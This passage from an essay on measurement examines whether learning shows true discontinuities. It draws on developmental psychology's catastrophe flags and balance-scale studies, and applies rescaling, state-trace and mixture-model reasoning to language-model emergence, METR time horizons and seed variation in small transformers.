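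These results contradict Ganger and Brent's less directly than they seem to, because Dandurand and Shultz excluded lasting changes from a slow rate to a faster one, which is what Ganger and Brent were looking for. Some of the short spurts Dandurand and Shultz found could be busy weeks. They also assumed that a child learned nothing on days with missing records, which might create a small spurt when the diary resumed. The number of spurts depends too much on smoothing to be a good basis for counting stages.

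### Effects that rescaling can remove

Psychologists who study memory faced the same problem when they compared how quickly people forget. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes a case in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Their scores are higher in the first condition and fall less over time. Whether they forget more slowly in that condition depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible relations, all of which fit the same four scores. Under two of them, forgetting is slower in the first condition. Under the third, it is equally fast in both, and under the fourth, it is faster in the first.

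Here is a similar example with language models. Two models get the same extra training, and their exact-match scores on ten-token answers rise from 1% to 6% and from 20% to 45%. If errors on different tokens are independent, the gains look like this:

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% to 6% | 20% to 45% | Large model |
| Accuracy per token | 63% to 75% | 85% to 92% | Small model |
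| Proportional cut in loss per token | 39% | 50% | Large model |

We can't tell from these results whether the extra training helps the large model more without first justifying one of the measures. This dependence on the measure is common in claims about emergence, where researchers often argue that more data or a new prompting method helps large models in particular.

Some effects survive any rescaling that preserves the order of scores. If a small model beats a large one before extra training and loses to it afterward, no such rescaling can undo the reversal. Loftus calls this a crossover interaction and argues that it is the only kind of interaction researchers can interpret without knowing more about how ability translates into scores. Researchers still need enough data to establish a crossover, because the measured averages might cross by chance when the true ones do not.

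It helps to know even part of how one metric converts to another. Exact match, for example, compresses differences in per-token accuracy between weak models and stretches them between strong ones. If the gap between two models' exact-match scores shrinks as both improve, the gap in their per-token accuracy must be shrinking too. If the exact-match gap grows, as in a typical emergence plot, the per-token gap could be shrinking or growing.

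Researchers can also run a stricter test with three levels of each factor. With Loftus's figures relabeled as the accuracy of three model sizes after three amounts of training, the table is:

| | Little text | More text | Most text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Medium | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Small | 10% | 35% | 40% |

More text seems to help the large model most. But perhaps there is a measurement scale on which size and text each contribute a fixed amount, and the contributions simply add. If so, two comparisons in the table imply a third. The large model with more text beats the medium model with the most text (70% to 65%), so large + more > medium + most. The medium model with little text beats the small model with more text (45% to 35%), so medium + little > small + more. Adding the two inequalities and canceling what appears on both sides gives

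large + little > small + most

The table matches this prediction, with 50% against 40%, so the apparent extra benefit for the large model could come from the measurement scale. If the small model had scored 55% with the most text, the prediction would have failed, and no rescaling could have made the two effects additive. Every row and column would still have been in the same order, so this test can detect an interaction without a crossover.

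### Plotting one score against another

Donald Bamber's state-trace analysis, introduced in 1979, drops the learning curve's horizontal axis and plots a learner's score on one task against the same learner's score on another. If one hidden variable drives both scores, and neither score falls as that variable rises, all the points must lie along a single rising curve. Renumbering either score may bend the curve, but it can't change which point is higher or farther to the right.

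For example, a researcher might save three checkpoints of a small model and three of a large one, and test each on reading and arithmetic.

| Checkpoint | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Small, early | 30% | 2% |
| Small, middle | 40% | 5% |
| Small, late | 50% | 12% |
| Large, early | 45% | 8% |
| Large, middle | 60% | 30% |
| Large, late | 70% | 60% |

The large model gains 52 points in arithmetic and the small one only 10, although they make similar gains in reading. A single hidden variable, such as general skill with text, could explain all twelve scores, because when the checkpoints are put in order of reading score, their arithmetic scores also rise at every step (2, 5, 8, 12, 30 and 60%). On this explanation, the large model has moved farther along the same curve rather than crossed an arithmetic threshold that the small model hasn't reached.

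Suppose instead that the large model's early checkpoint had scored 20% in arithmetic. It would be worse than the small model's late checkpoint at reading (45% against 50%) but better at arithmetic (20% against 12%). Two checkpoints like these form a discordant pair. No single variable that always helps both tasks can produce such a pair, so the large model must have some advantage in arithmetic beyond its general skill. The test needs models whose scores overlap, because if the large model beat the small one at everything from the start, no pair of checkpoints from the two models could be discordant.

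It also needs many questions. With 100 questions per task, both differences in the example could easily be due to chance. With 2,000, the 5-point difference in reading would be about three times its standard error, and the arithmetic difference would be about seven times its standard error.

Ashby and Bamber (2022) warn in *State trace analysis* that the method can show how many hidden variables are changing, but not how many separate systems are at work. A model with 27 internal processes might still vary in only one respect. They also dispute the common assumption that a hidden variable must push a score in the same direction throughout. In one of their examples, a person divides attention between two features of an object. Attending more to the first feature steadily improves performance on a task that depends only on that feature. On a task that depends equally on both, performance improves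 until attention is evenly divided and then gets worse. The points lie on a single humped curve, and some are discordant even though only one variable has changed.

This matters for language models because scores on hard questions sometimes fall before they rise. In that case, a single variable might produce a discordant pair, and only closely spaced checkpoints could show whether the points form one bent curve or two separate ones. A third task would also help, because when scores are plotted in three dimensions, one changing variable produces a curve, two produce a surface, and three or more can fill a volume.

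State-trace analysis doesn't directly test for a threshold. If arithmetic and reading depended on the same hidden variable, the points would never be discordant, even if arithmetic appeared suddenly at one value of that variable. Ashby and Bamber note that their more general theorem requires small changes in the hidden variable to cause small changes in performance, which may exclude models with a true tipping point, including one that van der Maas and Molenaar proposed for child development. The method is therefore best at testing whether an ability that seems to jump has a cause of its own.

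### What remains after rescaling

The following table assumes a continuous rescaling that always gives a higher number to a higher score.

| Feature of the data | Survives? |
|---|---|
| Which of two checkpoints scores higher | Yes |
| A dip, a peak or a reversal | Yes |
| A completely flat stretch | Yes |
| The order in which two scores leave chance | Yes |
| A true gap between two values | Yes, but its size can change |
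| A discordant pair of points | Yes |
| Slope | No |
| Inflection or acceleration | No |
| The date of fastest improvement | No |

A five-year-old's dip below chance on the conservation task survives any rescaling. So does a stretch where a model stays exactly at chance, which makes Du and colleagues' threshold on MMLU harder to dismiss than an ordinary steep curve. But the stretch has to be completely flat, because rescaling can magnify even a tiny improvement into a steady rise. The faster fall in LaMDA's loss on phonetic transliteration is a change of slope, so it depends on loss being the right scale. Kangaslahti and colleagues dated hidden breakthroughs by the point where each curve accelerated most, so those dates are uncertain for the same reason.

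The order in which abilities appear survives a change of scale only if researchers fix what counts as appearing. If arithmetic rises above chance at step 1,000 and translation at step 2,000, rescaling the scores won't reverse the order. If researchers instead compare when each score reaches 50%, rescaling won't change the order as long as they convert the cutoff too. But 50% may be a much harder standard in arithmetic than in translation, and a different pair of cutoffs could reverse the order.

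A gap is the most direct sign of a discontinuity, but it has to appear in a continuous score, because a pass mark creates gaps even when the underlying performance improves smoothly. Researchers see only a limited number of checkpoints, so an apparent gap may be a steep rise between two of them. Adding checkpoints helps distinguish a steep rise from a gap, because the largest score difference between neighboring checkpoints keeps shrinking if the curve is continuous but not if it has a gap. Rescaling can merge or separate clusters of scores from different training runs, so a claim that the runs form two groups also needs a justified measurement scale.

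### Hours and doublings

The same ambiguity affects what may be the best-known chart of AI progress. METR, a research nonprofit, gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. That success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

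*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

| Model | Time horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 7 | 1.3 |

The second gain is more than two and a half times the first when measured in hours, but the two are nearly equal when measured in doublings. The estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

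By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing models' capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR had already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

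where H₀ is the horizon at the start. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

which is a straight line. Going from 1 hour to 2 takes as long as going from 16 to 32. On a chart in hours, the newest models will seem to have leaped ahead of everything before them, but the same would have been true at any earlier date.

Both charts are accurate. Hours are useful for judging how much work a model can take over. Doublings are more useful for forecasting, since METR found that exponential growth fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear growth did. Measuring growth in doublings also cancels some errors. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But multiplying all the horizons by the same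 number does not change their ratios, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One error that might not cancel, which the writer could not test, is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

Even in doublings, progress hasn't been perfectly steady. Cotra puts the pace from 2019 through 2025 at slightly less than two doublings a year, but her estimates for the two Claude models are 1.3 doublings apart after only two and a half months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that several measures sped up around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024, though it cautions that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. An acceleration measured in doublings could still disappear on a different scale.

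It is also doubtful that every doubling is an equally large step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In the simpler of their two statistical models, the log-odds that an AI model completes a task are

α − β · f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability, β is a constant, t is the human time for the task, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line, so that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let f bend and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both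 are tenfold increases.

The flat region can create a jump even on the logarithmic chart. The time horizon is the value of t at which α = β · f(log₂ t), so a small increase in ability moves the horizon by

change in log₂ t ≈ change in α / (β × slope of f)

When the slope of f is close to zero, a slight improvement produces a huge increase in the horizon. On all 12 of their measures, Nguyen and Fithian's versions predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight-line version did, which is a good reason to take the bend seriously. They also found that ability, suitably rescaled, followed METR's original chart almost exactly, so the chart may track ability better than it tracks the length of task a model can complete.

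Nguyen and Fithian give each AI model a single ability and use the same slope, β, for all of them, so a model that is better at short tasks must also be better at long ones. State-trace analysis tests this same assumption. METR's original method lets each AI model have its own slope, so one model could be better at short tasks and another at long ones. With f kept straight, the version with a shared slope predicted results on new tasks better on 11 of the 12 measures. This gives some support to a single ability behind software tasks, though the shared slope may have done better partly because it leaves fewer numbers to estimate. A more direct test would be to search for discordant pairs, in which one model does better than the other on short tasks but worse on long ones. The result would be the same whether METR measured task length in hours or in doublings.

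## How psychologists test for a true transition

*Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory* (Raijmakers and Molenaar, 2004) reports that Brainerd thought nobody could test whether a child's development is discontinuous, because fast continuous growth can look the same. The usual reply is that a true transition should have observable effects besides a steep rise. In *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992), van der Maas and Molenaar took a list of such effects from catastrophe theory, and they and their colleagues then looked for these effects in children.

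### A model with two stable states

In catastrophe theory, a system settles into a stable state much as a ball settles in a valley. If the landscape changes shape slowly, the ball usually moves slowly along with its valley. But if the valley disappears, the ball rolls all the way to another one. The simplest landscape that produces jumps in both directions is called the cusp. Its height at position x is

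V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx

The ball can rest only where the ground is level, which means that

x³ − ax − b = 0

Here x is the behavior, such as a child's score on conservation tasks, and a and b describe the conditions. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Transitions in complex systems*, van der Maas illustrates a and b with a business card. Squeezing the card from its ends is like raising a, and pushing its middle sideways is like changing b. An unsqueezed card bends smoothly and springs back when the pushing stops. A squeezed card bulges to one side, and a hard enough push against the bulge makes it snap to the other side and stay there.

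For conservation, van der Maas and Molenaar chose two influences that conflict with each other. Perceptual misleadingness is how strongly the look of the task, such as the height of the liquid, suggests the wrong answer. Cognitive capacity is the child's ability to reason past appearances. In the version of the cusp they used, the two influences combine roughly as follows, with each measured from a neutral point:

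a = capacity + misleadingness

b = capacity − misleadingness

So a is the strength of the conflict, and b is how far reasoning has the upper hand.

Suppose that a = 3. The resting points are then the solutions of x³ − 3x = b:

| b | Lower state | Unstable middle | Upper state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | – | – |
| −1 | −1.88 | 0.35 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
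| 3 | – | – | 2.10 |

A child who starts at b = −3 has only one possible state, a low one. As b increases, the state rises gradually to −1 at b = 2, where the lower valley disappears and the state jumps to 2. If b then falls, the child stays in the upper state until b = −2, where the state drops from 1 to −2. This delay in both directions is hysteresis. For values of b between the two jumps, the child's state depends on the child's history. The middle solution is the top of a hill between the valleys, so the slightest disturbance sends the ball away from it.

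The jumps occur where 27b² = 4a³, which is at about b = ±0.38 when a = 1. If a is zero or negative, there are none. When a = 0, x is the cube root of b, so it climbs steeply from −0.46 to 0.46 as b goes from −0.1 to 0.1, but it passes through every value in between, and each one is stable. Van der Maas thinks this stability is the real difference between fast growth and a jump. If someone froze the conditions halfway through fast growth, the score would stay there, but halfway through a jump it would keep moving until it reached a stable state.

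The model can also accommodate the dip below chance among four- to six-year-olds. Van der Maas and Molenaar suppose that misleadingness and capacity are both weak in very young children, who guess. Misleadingness grows first, which pushes scores below chance. Capacity grows next, and the child enters the region where two states are possible. Finally, misleadingness fades and only the upper state is left. But this order is an extra assumption, and they made it knowing that scores dip, so the dip isn't evidence for the model.

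### The eight flags

Robert Gilmore derived eight observable signs, called catastrophe flags, that a system is in or near the region with two stable states.

| Flag | What a researcher would see |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | The score changes a lot while conditions change very little |
| Bimodality | Scores cluster in two groups |
| Inaccessibility | Learners can't stay at scores between the two groups |
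| Hysteresis | The switch up and the switch back happen at different points |
| Divergence | Learners who start out nearly alike end up in opposite states as the conflict grows |
| Anomalous variance | Behavior becomes erratic, and measures that normally agree stop agreeing |
| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance has an unusually large effect |
| Critical slowing down | Recovery from a disturbance takes unusually long |

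Van der Maas and Molenaar regard two of the flags, a sudden jump and bimodality, as necessary but not sufficient, because fast continuous growth can produce both. If each child takes only a week to improve, few will be midway through on the day of the test, and the scores will form two groups. Hysteresis and divergence are the strongest evidence, since the two researchers are certain that these flags are unique to catastrophe models. They think the other four are probably unique too, although inaccessibility is usually tested together with bimodality. In 1995 they called every flag except the jump and bimodality sufficient by itself, but recommended finding as many as possible. Van der Maas now says that no single flag is enough.

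The strongest flags are also the hardest to test. Researchers can look for the other six in the scores alone, but for hysteresis they have to move b slowly up and down, and for divergence they have to raise a. Noise can shrink hysteresis or remove it entirely. A ball that someone keeps shaking will hop into the deeper valley before its own has disappeared, so the two switching points move closer together. Slow responses can imitate hysteresis, because a person who always reports a switch late will seem to switch at different points in the two directions. Van der Maas and two colleagues still found hysteresis after dealing with this problem in a study of lights that seem to move either vertically or horizontally, depending on their spacing. Participants answered only after each trial had ended, and the trials varied in length, so a late report couldn't shift the apparent switching point.

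Bimodality is the easiest flag to check because each learner needs to be tested only once, though many learners are needed. Psychologists usually check for it with mixture models. They fit two overlapping distributions to the scores and test whether a single distribution fits as well. Van der Maas recommends starting here and reconsidering the hypothesis of a transition if there is only one group. He often looked for two groups in children's arithmetic scores but never found convincing evidence of them, which made him rethink how children learn arithmetic.

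In his Santa Fe Institute chapter, he also describes an unusually direct test of inaccessibility. Participants had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. They could be nearly 100% accurate if they took their time, or 50% accurate if they guessed. The experimenters rewarded them mainly for getting as close as possible to 75%. If accuracy varies smoothly with speed, people should be able to settle on a pace that gives 75%. Instead, they switched between quick guesses and careful answers, even when told to aim for the middle, and could reach 75% only as an average.

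Anomalous variance and the two flags that involve disturbances can appear before the jump, so they could help researchers predict it. But a useful warning sign must rarely miss a transition or give a false alarm, and van der Maas reports that this is difficult to achieve even in simulations.

### Testing the same children for seven months

According to van der Maas and Molenaar, no study before the 1990s had convincingly shown a sudden jump in conservation. Psychologists normally interviewed each child in person, which made it impractical to test many children often, so the two researchers put the task on a computer. In the usual problem, equal amounts end up at different heights. They added one where unequal amounts end up at the same height. A child who judges by height will say "more" on the first and "equal" on the second, and a conserver will get both right. On a few easy problems, height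 gave the correct answer, so a child who failed them was probably guessing. In a trial, the computer test and the traditional interview agreed on whether a child could conserve for 79 of 94 children.

The main study followed 101 children, aged six to ten, in four classes at one school. They took the test up to 11 times in seven months, mostly on their own. Forty-two judged by height at least once and never conserved, 20 conserved and never judged by height, and 8 mostly guessed or followed rules that made no sense. The researchers classified the remaining 31 as transitional because they used both the height rule and conservation at some point. Of these, 24 improved sharply between two sessions that the researchers estimated were about three weeks apart.

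They lined up the 24 records at the moment each child's scores rose and compared steady improvement across sessions with a single step from low to high as explanations of the scores. Together, the two accounted for 88% of the variation, but steady improvement added nothing significant once the step was included. The step also explained more of the variation than a sixth-order polynomial, a flexible curve that can change direction up to five times.

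That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had selected the 24 children for their sharp rise in scores and then aligned the records at the rise. A step was almost certain to fit well. It is more informative that 24 of 31 children changed so quickly. Even so, van der Maas and Molenaar admit that very fast continuous growth could produce the same data, because the sessions may have been too far apart. About a quarter of the planned test results were also missing, which would have left longer gaps for some children. Their best case is one child who changed during a pause of about 30 seconds between two parts of the same test. This child answered as a nonconserver in every earlier session and as a conserver in every later one.

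The evidence for anomalous variance was mixed. Transitional children answered repeated problems inconsistently, but children who mostly guessed were even less consistent. The transitional children also didn't stand out for switching between strategies. They accounted for 15 of the 27 cases in which a child answered "equal" to everything, and seven of them did this just before they began to conserve. They may have learned that pouring leaves equal amounts equal and applied this too widely. The pattern looks like an intermediate step, but the children who mostly guessed showed it on 5.1% of their tests, nearly as often as the transitional children (6.0%).

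To test for hysteresis, the researchers gave 65 children a ball of clay for comparison and rolled another into a sausage 10 centimeters long, then 20, 40 and 80, and back down. At each length, the child said whether the ball and the sausage weighed the same. If longer sausages are more misleading, a transitional child should change answers at a greater length on the way up than on the way down. But 43 children answered correctly throughout, and only two records showed the predicted delay. Five showed the reverse, with the child changing back sooner than expected. In a computer version with liquids, 4 of 80 children showed a hysteresis pattern. Van der Maas and Molenaar call the clay results inconclusive and suggest that the steps in length may have been poorly chosen. They add that only transitional children should show the effect, and the sample probably included few of them.

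### The balance scale

A later study had more success with a different task. A child sees a balance scale with weights on both sides, at various distances from the center, and predicts which side will go down. Younger children typically look only at the number of weights, which psychologists call Rule I. Under Rule II, children also consider distance, but only when the numbers are equal. Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, tested whether children move between these rules discontinuously. They gave 314 children aged six to ten a paper-and-pencil test, and another 302 an adapted version. Of the five flags they looked for, they found bimodality, inaccessibility, a sudden jump and hysteresis, but not divergence.

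Schapiro and McClelland's *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (2009) describes the first experiment in more detail. On a short test where Rule I should produce a score of 1 and Rule II a score of 4, 52% of children scored 1 and 24% scored 4, while only 13% scored 2 or 3. To test for hysteresis, Jansen and van der Maas used nine problems with equal numbers of weights. The difference in distance grew and then shrank over the series, because they expected a large difference to draw attention to distance. Twenty-six children began to answer correctly as the difference grew and kept doing so to the end, which counted as a sudden jump. Seven began to answer correctly but later reverted at a smaller difference than the one at which they had switched, which is hysteresis. Another 11 switched and reverted at the same difference. This pattern, called the Maxwell pattern,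 doesn't count as a flag, because a child who just notices large differences more easily than small ones would produce it.

In the control, the distances stayed the same and only the shade of the weights changed. Nine children still made a sudden jump, so some of the 26 may have changed their answers only because they had seen so many similar problems. No child showed hysteresis in the control. To test for divergence, the researchers compared problems with one weight on each side to problems with five. They expected the larger number to make the children more inclined to judge by weight and to split them more cleanly into two groups, but it made no significant difference.

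The evidence for the strongest flag comes from only seven of the 314 children. But most of the children weren't close to changing rules, so the proportion must have been higher among those who were.

### The same tests on a neural network

In 1989, James McClelland published a small neural network that learned to solve balance-scale problems. It had 20 input units for the weights and distances, four units in the middle and two for the answer. Its connections changed slightly after each example, yet its answers resembled those produced by the rules children use. In 1996, Raijmakers and colleagues rebuilt the network, applied these same tests, based on catastrophe theory, and found no evidence of a stage transition. They concluded that networks of this kind couldn't reproduce what similar tests had found in children. In a second simulation, the network seemed to learn links between particular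 stimuli and responses rather than general rules. They left open whether a different kind of network might develop in stages.

Schapiro and McClelland later gave the original network the test that Jansen and van der Maas had used. Its scores fell into two groups, but it showed neither sudden jumps nor hysteresis. It couldn't have, because its connections were frozen during testing and one problem had no effect on the next. A hysteresis test only makes sense if the learner can carry something over from one measurement to the next, so a language model with frozen weights and a fresh prompt for each question would also fail, whatever had happened during its training.

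Schapiro and McClelland therefore added random noise and let the network adjust its attention during the test. After each answer, the network changed how much weight and distance influenced it, in whichever direction would have made the answer it had just given more definite. They ran 30 of these networks and tested each at 56 points in training.

| Pattern in the hysteresis test | 314 children | Original network | Extended network |
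|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Maxwell | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

Like the children, the extended network showed four of the flags but not divergence. Schapiro and McClelland argue that the network was nevertheless changing gradually, so the flags don't prove that children change discontinuously. Most of the network's apparent jumps occurred at small differences in distance, which suggests that it was already somewhat sensitive to distance and became slightly more so. Many children also changed gradually. Among those who scored 1 before the hysteresis test and improved afterward, 57% reached only 2 or 3, compared with 89% for the network, so children went straight from one rule to the other more often. Eleven children also made sudden jumps only when the difference in distance was large, and the network's gradual mechanism explains these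 jumps less well.

This is the most serious challenge to the flags, but it isn't decisive. The added mechanism makes each answer strengthen the tendency that produced it, and such feedback can create two stable states. The network may therefore have had a small but real discontinuity in its attention, even though it learned gradually between tests. Smooth equations don't rule this out, since the cusp's equation is smooth too. A more direct test would be to set the network's attention halfway between the two ways of answering and see whether it stayed there.

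In the studies of children, hysteresis over a few minutes of testing suggests that a child's current way of answering resists change, but it doesn't show that learning over several years has two stable states.

Neural networks can have true transitions. Raijmakers and Molenaar describe a network that sorts patterns into categories, using one group of units to represent the categories. As they gradually changed the range of the connections among these units, the network's activity changed abruptly at certain points. At some settings, only one unit stayed active at a time, so each category had its own unit. At other settings, several units were active together and could jointly represent a category. The 1996 result therefore doesn't apply to neural networks in general. But the researchers set the range of the connections themselves, so this network didn't reach a transition by learning.

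### Objections to the method

Critics attacked catastrophe theory soon after it became fashionable in the 1970s. In the best-known attack, published in *Nature* in 1977, Zahler and Sussmann argued that the theory's applications to behavior made no testable predictions and that researchers could move the cusp to suit the data. Van der Maas considers these problems largely solved, because the flags are testable predictions and statistical methods can now fit the cusp to data. Some difficulties remain.

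Van der Maas and Molenaar call their model preliminary because they couldn't fully justify their choice of control variables, misleadingness and capacity. They had no separate evidence for capacity, which could mean short-term memory, general maturity or something more specific. An earlier model by Peter Preece also used misleadingness but predicted a jump between two wrong answers, while theirs predicted a jump from a wrong answer to the right one. Most of the flags don't depend on the choice of control variables, so a study can support a discontinuity without identifying its cause. But hysteresis and divergence do depend on it. If researchers fail to find them, as with divergence on the balance scale, there may be no discontinuity, or the researchers may have varied the wrong variable.

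Fitting the cusp to data is also hard. Ordinary regression predicts one value of x for each combination of a and b, whereas the cusp can allow two stable values and an unstable one between them. Two early methods treated all three values alike, so children who scored in the supposedly inaccessible region improved the fit when they should have counted against the model. Van der Maas prefers Loren Cobb's method, which treats the most common scores as stable states and the rare ones between them as unstable. According to *The cusp catastrophe model as cross-sectional and longitudinal mixture structural equation models* (2015), catastrophe models are not more widely used partly because fitting and comparing them is difficult.

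Smoothly rescaling the scores can also change the results of Cobb's method. Suppose that the log-odds of a correct answer follow a single bell curve across learners, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. When converted to accuracy, the same data have two peaks, with about 23% of learners scoring below 10%, another 23% above 90%, and only 5% between 45% and 55%. A researcher would see evidence of two states in the accuracy scores but not in the log-odds. *Transformation* (2005), by Wagenmakers and colleagues, offers a correction based on how strongly the score fluctuates at each level. Researchers can estimate these fluctuations only by following the score over time, so testing each learner once isn't enough.

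Even a well-established transition on one task wouldn't amount to a stage in Piaget's sense. Children do seem to learn a particular conservation task rather suddenly, but they may not learn another for two years, a lag Piaget called *décalage*. Van der Maas set out to prove Piaget's hypothesis and now thinks he clarified the question, but he calls it "debatable" whether he proved the theory.

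## Whether training runs fall into two groups

Researchers can check whether language model training runs fall into two groups by comparing runs that differ only in their random seed. If some runs of a given size master a skill while others fail at it completely, a jump between two sizes may be due more to luck than to size.

### Sorting 779 people into one group or two

*It's a Catastrophe!* (Visser and Speekenbrink, 2014) demonstrates the usual test on four balance-scale problems. Each problem had the same number of weights on both sides, so only their distance from the fulcrum mattered. The 779 participants said whether the scale would tip left, tip right or balance.

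The simplest explanation of their scores is that everyone has the same probability p of solving a problem. The chance of getting k problems right out of four is then

B(k, p) = C(4, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(4−k)

where C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems from four. A second explanation lets p rise smoothly with age, from 0.153 at age 6 to 0.955 at age 16. The third is a mixture model, in which a share π of the people have one probability and the rest have another:

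P(k) = π · B(k, p₁) + (1 − π) · B(k, p₂)

An algorithm searches for the values of π, p₁ and p₂ that make the observed scores most probable, without anyone sorting the people beforehand. Here, it estimated that 69% of people have a probability of 0.95 and 31% have a probability of 0.05.

| Problems right | People | Mean age | One group predicts | Two groups predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 202 | 9.1 | 9 | 197 |
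| 1 | 30 | 10.9 | 75 | 42 |
| 2 | 31 | 10.6 | 228 | 11 |
| 3 | 67 | 11.9 | 309 | 92 |
| 4 | 449 | 13.1 | 157 | 438 |

A model with more adjustable numbers can usually fit better, so Visser and Speekenbrink compared the three with a score that penalizes them, the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln(likelihood) + m ln(n)

Here m is the number of adjustable numbers and n is the number of people. A lower score is better. With 779 people, each extra adjustable number adds 6.7 points. The one-group model scored 3,577, the gradual model 2,647 and the two-group model 1,822.

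The gradual model beats the one-group model because age clearly matters. But the gradual model also implies that children of about nine and a half have an even chance of solving each problem and should most often get two right, and hardly anyone of any age did. Children in the low group were probably using Rule I and predicting that the scale would balance. They weren't guessing, since a guess among three answers would be right a third of the time.

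However, the comparison left out a serious alternative. The gradual model gives everyone of the same age the same probability of a correct answer, but people of the same age could differ smoothly and widely. Suppose that the log-odds of a correct answer follow a single bell curve across all 779 people. A curve with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 8.1 fits the five counts with a BIC of roughly 1,790, slightly better than the two-group model. Although this curve is continuous, the odds of success grow more than 3,000-fold with each standard deviation, so nearly everyone is almost always right or almost always wrong. Four problems per person are too few to distinguish this curve from two groups.

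### How one group can look like two

The same ambiguity affects any histogram of accuracy, because learners with very different log-odds can all score near 0%, or all near 100%. A single bell curve of log-odds can therefore produce two peaks in accuracy, as in the earlier example, but only if it is wide enough.

Let x be a learner's log-odds and w the corresponding accuracy, and suppose that x follows a bell curve centered on even odds with variance σ². The height of the accuracy distribution at w is the height of the bell curve at x divided by w(1 − w), which is how fast accuracy changes with log-odds. Setting its slope to zero gives

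x = σ²(2w − 1)

One solution is always x = 0, which corresponds to an accuracy of 50%. Close to zero, 2w − 1 is about x/2, so the right-hand side rises with a slope of σ²/2. If the variance σ² is above 2, the right-hand side at first rises faster than x, but it can never exceed σ², so x eventually overtakes it. This creates one more solution on each side of zero. In *Unit-log-symmetric models*, Vila, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that the distribution has one hump when the variance is 2 or less and two humps when it is greater.

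| Standard deviation of log-odds | Accuracy at the humps | Height of humps relative to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – |
| 1.5 | 22% and 78% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 2% and 98% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.01% and 99.99% | 22 |

If the bell curve is centered elsewhere, it has to be wider to produce two humps. Exact-match scoring can also push scores toward the extremes. If an answer has 40 tokens and errors are independent, runs that get 90%, 99% and 99.9% of tokens right score 1.5%, 67% and 96%.

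Using loss instead of accuracy removes hard cutoffs, but one bell curve of log-odds can still produce two humps in the distribution of losses. A similar calculation shows that this can happen for the loss on a single token if the variance of the log-odds is above 4. With a mean of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 3, for example, the humps lie at losses of about 0.01 and 4.4, even though only about 7% of the runs give the correct token a probability above 50%.

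Mixture models can also go wrong when a single group is lopsided, because two bell curves fit a lopsided hump better than one. Hartigan's dip test avoids this by assuming nothing about the shape of a hump. For each score, it takes the share of runs at or below that score. If there is one hump, this share climbs increasingly fast up to the hump and increasingly slowly after it. If there are two, it climbs, levels off and climbs again. The dip is the largest gap between the observed curve and the closest curve that a single hump could produce. It reaches its maximum, 0.25, when half the runs score 0 and half score 1. But the dip test can't detect the log-odds artifact, since accuracy does have two humps in that case.

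### Hundreds of runs on counting and addition

In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, the psychologists Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007) used latent class analysis, a mixture method, to examine neural networks that had learned the balance-scale task. For transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, some of the most extensive evidence comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which trained small transformers with 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition.

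In the counting task, the model received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. It was trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. The addition models were trained on lengths of up to 35 and tested at length 40. They wrote their answers backward, with markers to help line up the digits. The researchers varied model size either by adding layers or by giving each layer more attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens.

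At many sizes, the runs split into a successful cluster and an unsuccessful one, so the researchers could find almost any growth curve they wanted by choosing a seed. On the counting task, seed 93 produced a dramatic jump between two sizes, while seed 205 improved in nearly a straight line. But the starting weights of models of different sizes aren't meaningfully related, even when the models share a seed, so each point on a seed's curve is effectively a separate random draw from the runs at that size.

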